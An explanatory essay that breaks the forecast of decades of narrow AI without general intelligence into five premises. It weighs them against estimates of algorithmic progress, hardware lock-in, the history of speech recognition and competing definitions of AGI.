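# Can today's deep-learning methods support decades of narrow AI without reaching general intelligence?

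## The claim and the premises it rests on

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, machine translation, speech recognition and image generators. It has dominated the field since the early 2010s, and the people who work on it disagree about where it leads. Some expect that within a few years it will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people do. Others expect existing methods to keep producing useful, specialised systems for hospitals, factories and offices for decades, while AGI stays out of reach.

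The forecast that today's deep-learning methods will support decades of narrow AI without reaching general intelligence is problematic partly because it sounds like common sense. It combines several largely unrelated claims, and people tend to treat good evidence for one as evidence for all of them. Separating the claims takes a little knowledge of how deep-learning systems work.

### How a network learns

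A neural network turns one set of numbers into another through a series of simple arithmetic steps called layers. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output might be the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Each layer's calculation depends on its weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The largest models have many billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is meaningless.

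Training starts from a measure of error, which the field calls the loss. If the photograph does show a cat and the network puts the probability at 0.3, the loss is high; at 0.95 it is low. Every step in the chain is smooth in the mathematical sense, so the computer can work out, for each weight, whether nudging it upward would raise the loss or lower it, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a short way downhill:

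new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

This is gradient descent. The loss falls over many examples, and the network learns to tell cats from dogs without a programmer describing what a cat looks like.

For years, the right answers used in training came mostly from people labelling pictures by hand. Pretraining avoids this labelling by hiding part of some existing data and having the network fill it in. A language model learns to predict the next word in a large share of the text on the internet, which produces a general-purpose model that developers can use for many tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a scoring rule rates it, and an update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Nobody needs to know the best move in advance, as long as they can recognise success, such as a won game of Go or a program that passes its tests.

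After training, developers normally freeze the model's weights and run it on inputs that were not in the training data. The model becomes part of a product that also includes other software and people who check its output. A narrow application is a system for one kind of task, such as reading scans in a hospital. An insurer's claims assistant is also narrow, even when it is built on a general-purpose language model. "The toolkit" here means the network designs, the training methods, and the software and chips they run on.

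### Chollet's thought experiment

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, is optimistic about the unused potential of existing methods in the closing chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025), a textbook he wrote with Matthew Watson. He thinks that even if technical progress stopped for the next ten years, applying existing algorithms to every problem they fit would transform most industries. He adds that deploying deep learning to its full potential "will likely take multiple decades".

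The ten years without progress are a supposition, not a prediction, and in the same paragraph Chollet describes progress as incredibly fast. The "multiple decades" are how long it would take to put deep learning to full use. He gives no date for general intelligence in either remark.

Chollet made both halves of this argument before the current chatbots appeared. In Manning's 2017 early-access draft of the first edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, he observed that industry had yet to apply most of deep learning's research findings, or had not applied them to the full range of problems they could solve. He pointed out that the reader's doctor and accountant did not yet use AI. Full deployment "may take a while", he wrote, and the opening chapter of the third edition repeats that line almost word for word. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a Keras blog post adapted from the 2017 book,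 he wrote that the ability to map one kind of data onto another, given plenty of human-labelled examples, was a game-changer for essentially every industry but still a very long way from human-level AI.

The claim about deployment hardly changed in eight years, but the list of things deep learning could not do changed a great deal. The 2017 draft listed believable dialogue systems and human-level translation between arbitrary languages as likely to stay elusive for a long time; the third edition lists chatbot assistants and human-level machine translation among the achievements. In the Keras post, Chollet went further, writing that even with millions of product descriptions paired with the matching source code, nobody could train a deep-learning model to read a description and generate the codebase. By early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,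 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, listed coding among the fields in which leading models perform competently, and OpenAI was describing one of its coding models as instrumental in its own creation.

Chollet partly answers this in the third edition, where he writes that by 2024 the field had begun moving to techniques that let a model search or adapt while it works on a problem, unlike the one-way mapping he criticised in 2017. That seems fair, but it means that "existing methods" covered more techniques in 2025 than in 2017, and a limit that held for the earlier set turned out not to hold for the larger one.

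Michael Nielsen, who wrote a widely read online textbook on neural networks in the mid-2010s, reached a similar timescale for a different reason, which was that he thought interface design would be the slow part. In the chapter *On the future of neural networks*, he predicted that most products built on machine learning would fail, because even the best algorithm cannot rescue a badly conceived user interface. He expected some to succeed and, over the next few decades, to change how people relate to computers.

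### Three claims that sound alike

Chollet and Nielsen both support a weak version of the forecast, that much remains to be built with what already exists. This would be true even if all AI research stopped today.

The middle version is that today's methods lack something general intelligence needs. Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, put it in a form that many sceptics would still sign, namely that other techniques must supplement deep learning if the field is to reach AGI. Chollet agrees. In the third edition he says that scaling up models and data has proven insufficient, because the underlying approach is still to fit fixed curves to data, and that the field needs further conceptual advances. (His theory of why this limits generalisation is a subject in itself.)

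The strong version of the claim predicts decades of narrow AI without general intelligence. This version matters for anyone planning a career, a pension fund or a regulatory agency, but it is much harder to find someone who has argued for it in full. Chollet comes close in the 2017 draft, where he says that human-level general intelligence appears to be so far off that there is no way to predict how long it will take. That is a weaker position than predicting a late date. In the third edition, he names candidates for the missing ingredient, including systems that combine learned pattern recognition with explicit algorithms, and a search for working programs guided by deep learning. He gives no dates for them, so citing him for the strong version overstates what he wrote.

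### Five premises

To get to the strong version one has to hold all of the following.

1. Stability: developers can build the applications of the coming decades by refining today's toolkit, without replacing it.
2. Reach: the toolkit can support a large number of valuable narrow applications that do not yet exist.
3. Pace: building and adopting those applications will take decades.
4. Shortfall: the toolkit, however far developers scale and refine it, does not produce general intelligence.
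5. Delay: researchers will not find and develop the methods that would produce general intelligence for decades.

History gives some support to the premise that deep learning's core methods are stable. As Chollet recounts in the 2017 draft, researchers already understood two of the key ideas behind modern image recognition in 1989, and a standard design for handling sequences dates from 1997 and had barely changed since. A shortage of data and computing power held the field back through the 1990s and 2000s, until the internet and cheap graphics chips relieved it. Chollet said that people might not still use neural networks in twenty years, but that whatever replaced them would directly inherit their core concepts.

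Stability and shortfall are hard to defend together, because each is more plausible under a different definition of "refining the toolkit". Under a broad definition, almost any new idea counts as a refinement, which makes stability safer. But shortfall then has to cover all those new ideas too, so it becomes the claim that no descendant of deep learning, however much it has changed, will ever amount to general intelligence. A narrow definition makes shortfall easier to defend, but stability then starts to fail every time somebody publishes a good new training method. A defender of the strong version needs one definition that works for both premises, and it is not obvious that there is one.

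Reach is the least disputed of the five premises. Marcus quotes a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Many tasks fit that description. People who expect AGI by 2030 also accept this premise, but they think it understates what deep learning can do.

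The pace of adoption depends on more than slow committees. In their textbook's passage on practical workflow, Chollet and Watson write that the hard part of a project is often not the network but deciding what to predict and from what data, finding a measure of success, and monitoring how the system behaves once real users have it. Better models shorten some of that work, but a hospital still has to decide what it wants to measure.

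### Why reach and pace are not enough

Reach and pace can both be true without ruling out general intelligence. Hospitals, courts and shipping firms could still be installing narrow systems and finding new uses for them in 2050, even if a laboratory had trained a system in 2031 that met any reasonable definition of general intelligence. Similarly, airlines were still finding new routes for propeller aircraft when jets arrived. A large stock of unused applications shows that a technology has been underused, but it doesn't indicate how soon a better one will arrive.

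Sarma and colleagues make the same point by separating three moments: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when products put it into wide use, and when it begins to show in productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Adding shortfall does not close the gap either. If today's methods lack an ingredient, somebody might find it in 2029. Only delay turns "something is missing" into "something will be missing for decades", and delay is a claim about the future of research, on which a catalogue of current failures has limited bearing. (Delay on its own is idle, too. If the toolkit is already sufficient, it makes no difference how long the alternatives take.)

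The premises also depend on one another, which makes the strong version more fragile than the list suggests. Estimates of pace come from earlier technologies, which people had to install. Sarma and colleagues note that sufficiently capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment, so an early arrival of general intelligence could undermine the pace premise as well as the delay premise. The reach premise can also weaken the delay premise, since AI research includes many tasks that narrow tools can help with. Some sceptics reply that current architectures may be unable even to invent their successors, in which case people would still have to supply the decisive ideas. The RAND report treats this as an especially strong form of the insufficiency view. If these sceptics are wrong, every good research tool that the current toolkit yields shortens the wait for the next toolkit.

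Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five being true a chance of about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). At 90 per cent each, the chance is about 59 per cent. The premises are not independent, so neither figure is an estimate. But even then, all five being true can't be more probable than the least probable premise, which for most people will be shortfall or delay, not the premises about deployment for which the evidence is easiest to collect.

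### The route through scarcity

AI might also stay narrow for decades even if today's methods could produce general intelligence at sufficient scale, because developers might run out of money, chips, electricity or data first. Sarma and colleagues list several things that could bring on another "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, including computing bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They also cite an estimate that language models will have used up the available stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They raise the possibility of long stagnation but don't develop it, and for most of their analysis they assume that investment continues.

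On this route, the methods are adequate but the inputs are scarce. It still needs something like delay, because a more efficient method could make the inputs go further, and the scarcity would have to outlast every such improvement for decades. The two routes would also have different observable effects. If shortfall is true, certain kinds of failure should persist however much computing power goes into training, whereas if scarcity is the obstacle, each increase in computing power should keep improving results until the increases stop.

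### Where the camps stand

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. They present the camps as ideal types and expect real people to straddle them. Their report synthesizes other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of its text while the human team directed and checked the work, so its value here is as an overview of the argument.

"Scaling maximalists" expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, through larger versions of current systems, incremental improvements, and growing help from AI in research. They reject the shortfall premise outright, and most also expect rapid adoption. The report's example is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

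"Paradigm shift advocates" accept the shortfall premise. They think deep learning is a sound foundation but that something new still has to be built on it, and they disagree about how long that will take. Those who expect targeted innovations to be enough imply a date for AGI from the mid-2030s through the 2040s. The more sceptical, who expect to need a new paradigm, imply the 2050s or later, and the report places Marcus in this group. If "decades" means at least two, counting from 2026, the strong version of the claim requires that general intelligence not arrive before 2046. The sceptics' dates all meet that condition, but much of the earlier range does not.

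"Economic skeptics" doubt that AGI-level capability would quickly change the economy, given regulation, the cost of reorganising firms, political opposition and the slowness of anything that involves physical machinery. They expect the transformation in the 2040s or later, but may hold any view about when the capability itself arrives. Their position supports the claim that change will be slow, but it could be right even if the strong version of the claim is false.

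The strong version therefore needs a view of research from the sceptical end of one camp and a view of adoption from another. Not all well-known critics of current methods hold that view of research. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the report's main example of a paradigm shift advocate, holds that language models which work by predicting the next word cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. He therefore holds the shortfall premise about as firmly as anyone, at least for language models. But in October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities.

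## What belongs to today's toolkit, and how much it still changes

LeCun criticizes language models, but he wants to replace them with another family of neural networks, also trained by gradient descent. Whether he thinks today's toolkit falls short therefore depends on what the toolkit includes. The same is true of most people in this debate, and few of them say what they include.

### The layers

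The lowest layer is the chain of smooth calculations whose weights a computer adjusts by gradient descent. Because the calculations must be smooth, gradient descent can't directly write a conventional program, which makes exact yes-or-no decisions. A tiny change to one of that program's rules usually changes its output abruptly or not at all, so there is no slope to follow.

The next level up is the architecture, the pattern in which layers connect. *Deep Learning with Python* treats an architecture as a set of assumptions about the data. A convolutional network applies the same small calculation at every position in an image, which assumes that a feature such as an ear looks the same wherever it appears. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, takes in the whole sequence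 and uses a calculation called attention to adjust its representation of each word based on the others. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise.

Today's toolkit also includes a standard order of training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes pretraining followed by several rounds of fine-tuning, some with example answers and some with reinforcement learning. Pretraining used to take most of the computing power, but according to the report, the later stages have begun to use as much or even more over the last year.

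Developers can also change how a model answers without altering its weights. They can use more computation for each answer. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and some systems sample many attempts and search among them. Developers may also connect the model to a document store, a web search or a program that runs code.

The whole toolkit depends on chips and software. Nvidia made graphics processors for video games before it designed chips specifically for deep learning, and free software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow automatically calculates the slopes that gradient descent needs. A researcher whose new idea consists of standard parts can use these existing tools without having to build new ones.

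### Three boundaries

The broadest reasonable definition of today's toolkit includes all of deep learning, meaning any differentiable network that learns by gradient descent. A middle definition includes transformers, pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with the software that developers put around the finished model. Taken literally, this excludes the convolutional networks that read hospital scans, but nobody expects those to become generally intelligent, so including them wouldn't change the argument. A narrow definition includes only the methods in use on a fixed date.

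The research group AI Impacts collected arguments for pessimism about existing methods in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. It uses "current methods" to mean techniques that people already know, involving no "qualitatively new ideas". The phrase "qualitatively new ideas" comes from a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was describing a possible AGI that required no new understanding of how intelligence works. The group acknowledged that it had not defined "current methods" precisely.

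The two halves of that test classify some methods differently. "Already known" covers anything in a published paper, including networks that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons and run on special chips, yet Genewein and colleagues count a move to those networks as a possible paradigm shift. "Qualitatively new" depends on who is judging. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, call the rise of reasoning models a paradigm shift, while a year later Genewein and colleagues list the same technique as part of the current paradigm.

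Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the paradigm from shifts partly by how many people are working on them. They count longer memory and learning after deployment as evolutions because large research communities already pursue them with the biggest models. A shift would be something like a completely new architecture or optimisation method. This distinction is sensible for organising a survey but less suited to testing how stable the paradigm is. Any method that eventually replaces the transformer will have attracted a large research community by then, so it may look like an evolution.

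The table applies the three boundaries to some hard cases.

| Case | Wide: all deep learning | Middle: transformers, pretraining, reinforcement learning | Tight: methods in use in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning learned by reinforcement (2024) | In | In | In, though a line drawn in January 2024 would leave it out |
| Agent software, which lets a model use tools over many steps | The model is in; the program around it is ordinary code | In | In |
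| State-space models, which replace attention with a compact running summary | In | Out if taken literally; an evolution for Genewein and colleagues | Only the versions already in use |
| Weights updated after deployment | In, if gradient descent does the updating | Unclear: same network, but no longer frozen | Out of the standard recipe |
| LeCun's joint-embedding networks, which predict a summary of missing data instead of the data | In | Mostly out: the parts may be familiar, but the training goal is different | Out, as a research bet |
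| A network paired with a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof | The network is in; the checker is not | In, if the checker counts as a tool or a scoring rule | In |

The last case will probably cause the most disagreement. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs written in Lean, a language whose software checks them mechanically. Marcus has long argued that deep learning needs help from other techniques, and a proof checker is one, since it applies fixed rules instead of learned weights. An enthusiast can answer that a neural network found the proof. Both descriptions are accurate, so if such a combination turned out to be generally intelligent, the two sides could still disagree about whether today's toolkit had achieved it.

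These cases illustrate the trade-off between stability and shortfall. With the wide boundary, it is nearly safe to assume that the toolkit will stay stable. But the shortfall claim then has to cover every row of the table, so a particular mistake by a 2026 language model provides little evidence for it.

A tight boundary, which includes only the present recipe as it stands, reverses this. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, which makes it look nearly certain that today's methods will fall short. However, they expect some of the changes already under way to supply what AGI needs. A tight boundary also goes out of date quickly, and one drawn in January 2024 would not have lasted the year.

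One reason to prefer the middle boundary is that either premise could turn out to be false under it. The shortfall premise is then that transformers with pretraining and reinforcement learning won't reach general intelligence at any scale, and the stability premise is that people can keep building new applications for decades without replacing these methods.

### How fast the methods improve

One way to test whether the methods are stable is to measure how quickly they are improving. Researchers usually track how much training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs a third of the compute an old one did, algorithmic progress between them is 3x.

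The best-known figure for algorithmic progress is about 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every 8 months, which is about 2.8x a year. The 90 per cent interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, or about 64x to 1.5x a year.

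The 2025 estimate from Ho and colleagues is 6x. Most tests become too easy for new models within a few years, so they combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one capability score, C, and assumed a simple relation between score and compute:

C = k log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6.

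The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate from only three model families, each a version of Meta's Llama with four models. Llama 2 alone implies progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x. The full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which the researchers say they lacked the data to check.

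Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, got much higher numbers with a simpler method. For each capability level, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of how much each level should count was 57x. The slopes for individual levels ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x, and some of the lines pass through only two models.

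Unlike the other two studies, Scher measured how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with a capability that another model has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large model. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. Scher's data also include reasoning models, which do part of their computation when they answer a question, and measures of training compute don't include that part.

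A commenter on Scher's post objected that two famously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were producing the result. Scher removed them and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter also argued that a reliable method shouldn't produce such a huge spread, which seems harder to answer. Scher's overall guess is 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

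Ho's best guess, allowing for every stage of training, is about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x, though he says the guess could easily change. The evidence supports something like "several times a year", but not a much more precise figure.

### A few large changes or many small ones

Ho gives a reason to doubt that the toolkit is changing as much as an efficiency gain of several times a year suggests. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model should be about a million times more efficient. But both are transformers, and the design changes between them don't look nearly large enough to explain that gain.

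Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where the gains came from. They took a small transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. These components included the rule for updating weights, the method for tracking word order, and the step that keeps numbers in a sensible range. Most of the newer versions gave a gain of less than 2x. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, predicted a total of 21.7x over an older kind of network, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x.

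They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most gains did not, but a large exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent design that dominated language work before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency.

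The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a rule of thumb about how to split a fixed budget between a bigger network and more training data. The rule, an influential one from 2020, favoured bigger networks, but a 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that the two should grow at the same rate. The mistake wasted almost no compute in small runs, which helps explain why it lasted two years, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 budgets.

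| Source of the gain, at 2023 compute | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. The total is less than the roughly 22,000x that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies for the same period. The remaining factor of about 6.5 might come from better data, smaller innovations that nobody tested, or error in the extrapolation.

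Ho, reviewing an earlier version of the work, objected that this extrapolation ran across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested a 25 per cent error either way in the gap between the two trends, and found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that researchers have put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. The conclusion that a few changes account for most of the gain seems more reliable than the figure of 352.

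This result is also a problem for anyone who measures change by a yearly rate. Suppose a developer trains a series of transformers, each with more compute than the last, all using "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x, a growth rate of zero, when measured against an ordinary transformer. A fast rate against an old baseline may only mean that developers are getting more benefit from the transformer, discovered in 2017, as they add compute.

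Data is the other large part of the explanation. Beren Millidge (2025) argued for the claim in his title, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) later tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using every combination of yearly model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12.0x gain and better recipes gave 3.7x. The recipes start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so 3.7x is an estimate of the gain from refining the transformer.

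They warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. Much of it went into making very large training runs possible by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory, and small experiments can't show the value of that. Careful data filtering probably also helps small models more than large ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims expertise in training language models, gives a similar estimate of less than 10x from changes to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself. Its most useful example is nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years. The post roughly divides this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning methods and 2.5x from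 tuning the code to the machine. Those numbers are guesses made to fit the total, but they show how costs can fall this far without a new kind of network.

The experiments favour the view that a few changes produced most of the gains in the efficiency of the network itself. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to many incremental changes and give less credit to breakthroughs like the transformer. They may be right about data, where filtering gets a little better each year, and about the engineering of large training runs.

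This evidence is mixed on whether the toolkit is stable. Since 2017, people have built a great deal by training the same basic design with more compute and better data, as the premise predicts. But the biggest single gain came from replacing the design, and the refinements since then have been modest. Gundlach and colleagues infer that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. They add that at small scales, around 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the gain from hardware alone in a decade. A firm that trains its own small model for one narrow task has therefore benefited far less from this progress than the headline rates suggest.

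### Change that efficiency figures miss

Measures of efficiency are a poor guide to changes that let models do something new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between getting more performance out of the same compute and enabling qualitatively new capabilities, which better algorithms can also do. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho says that none of the yearly estimates fully captures what happens after pretraining, mainly because developers publish little about it.

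Reasoning models are the obvious example of how the toolkit still changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to them was equivalent to using about 10 times more pretraining compute, though they need much more computation per answer. In the study by Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a forecast made just before then would have been slightly too low. Their data also show progress nearly doubling in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on their scale, but this began in April 2024, several months before reasoning models arrived. Their method also detected a speed-up in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. Reasoning models came to lead the frontier, but it is less clear that they caused the acceleration.

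The network may also be starting to change again. Millidge writes that from 2022 to 2024 developers mostly scaled up models and data. By August 2025 he saw large laboratories adopting bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention. He also saw growing use of Muon, a new rule for updating weights, in place of the standard one. These changes still fit inside the middle boundary. Reasoning does too, but only because the boundary includes reinforcement learning, and in 2023 many people would have described the toolkit as pretraining with some refinement afterwards.

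### Lock-in

The transformer may also have lasted because leaving it is expensive. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She argues from the early history of computing that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures. She expects departing from established approaches to become more expensive for researchers as chips become more specialised.

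Deep learning won this lottery because chips built for video games happened to suit it. Graphics and deep learning both require doing the same simple arithmetic many times at once. The transformer won it too, because in training it can process every position in a sequence at the same time, which keeps a parallel chip busy, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one step before starting the next. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's advantage leaves out this gain in speed because they count operations, not hours.

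Chip designers have since adapted their products to transformers, the dominant architecture. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that this hardware is holding back text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly cleaning up all of it instead of adding one word after another. Nobody has shown that text diffusion would win on equal terms, and any such claim is hard to test because equal terms are hard to arrange.

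Testing whether a rival to the transformer works requires a large training run, which few organisations can afford for a long shot. Small experiments can mislead in either direction. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and one method could even do worse than another at small scale but better at large scale. Ho quotes the opposite complaint from Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones.

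Lock-in can loosen, though, because researchers also influence what chip makers build, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. Researchers can develop methods for hardware that isn't yet widely available, such as chips for networks in which most weights are zero, and so create a market for it.

Lock-in supports a forecast of stability, but it doesn't show that the toolkit is good enough. A method that survives because its rivals were never tested fairly may be noticeably worse than the best available, and its position could weaken quickly once a rival is tested fairly.

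### Two toolkits that people refined and then replaced

Speech recognition has been through this. From the 1980s until about 2010, most serious systems relied on hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. It assigns a probability to each move from one state to the next, and to each snippet of audio that a state might produce. To transcribe a recording, the program looks for the most likely sequence of states, and from that the most likely words.

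Engineers refined this approach for decades. They gave the same sound different states depending on the sounds around it, improved the statistics that linked states to audio, and added larger and larger tables of which words tend to follow which. This work produced dictation software and automated telephone menus, so for a long time the equivalent of the stability premise held.

Around 2010, researchers replaced the part of the speech recognizer that linked the Markov model's states to audio with a deep network and kept the rest. People could have called this a refinement then as reasonably as they call reasoning models a refinement now. Later systems dropped the Markov model and used a single network to convert sound to text. Dictation remained in use and got much better. Someone who predicted in 1995 that it had decades of useful development ahead would have been right, but hidden Markov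 models did not supply all of that development.

The second precedent comes from inside deep learning and complicates the case made earlier. In his 2017 draft, Chollet described the LSTM, a sequence design from 1997, as having barely changed. The transformer also appeared in 2017 and soon replaced the LSTM for most language work. Under the wide boundary, the toolkit remained stable because one deep network had replaced another, and Chollet's broader prediction about core concepts still stands. Under the middle boundary, the toolkit changed after twenty years of stability, and the transformer has so far lasted nine years.

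## Where narrow AI ends and general intelligence begins

Whether today's toolkit falls short of general intelligence depends on what counts as general intelligence and what the toolkit includes. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI was here, but neither defined the term. "Narrow" is just as hard to define, though fewer people argue about it.

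### Narrow in training, in ability or in use

People call a system narrow because its developers trained it on one kind of data for one purpose, because it can do only one kind of thing, or because someone is using it for only one job. Until general-purpose language models arrived, a system that was narrow in one of these ways was usually narrow in all three.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is narrow in all three ways. Its developers trained it on molecular structures, it predicts the positions of atoms, and biologists use it for those predictions. Gary Marcus calls it his favourite AI system partly because it is so specialised; he said in a talk that R&D World reported in spring 2026 that it doesn't try to write sonnets.

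A chess engine is narrow even though it beats every human player. Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) treats the level of a system's intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The method used to build an engine can be more general than the engine. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game.

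Suppose a company uses a general-purpose language model only to sort invoices. This application is narrow only in use, since the same model could draft a contract if someone changed the instruction. The model's training is harder to classify. Predicting the next word is as specific a task as winning at chess, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that this task is special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. If the company replaced the model with a small one trained to copy its sorting decisions, users might not notice a difference, but the application would then be narrow in ability too.

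A coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, is the hardest of these cases to classify. Its developers usually start with a broadly trained model and add reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Its use looks narrow because it does the work of one occupation. But an agent that can write a program or train a network to sort invoices can supply abilities it doesn't have itself.

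The reach premise, that many valuable narrow applications remain to be built, requires only that applications be narrow in use, while the shortfall premise is about what the underlying models can do. A survey in 2040 might find thousands of single-purpose AI products without showing whether the models underneath were generally intelligent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer, according to R&D World, that there would be one layer of AI, with very little added to point it at each application. If he is right, most applications will be narrow in use, and none of them will be evidence for the shortfall premise.

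### Definitions of general intelligence

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" since 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results of the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a report on a later survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility instead of adoption. This definition is very demanding because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery.

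The median answer was 2047, but for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, which they think full automation also requires. Wording probably matters too, since they note that framing alone can move estimates for a single definition by 10 to 15 years.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier to satisfy than the survey definition because it covers only "most" work, though "highly autonomous" adds a requirement about how the systems work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which would be difficult to test.

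Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in 2023 with a grid called "Levels of AGI". One side of the grid is generality. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the wording, a narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The other side is performance:

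- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

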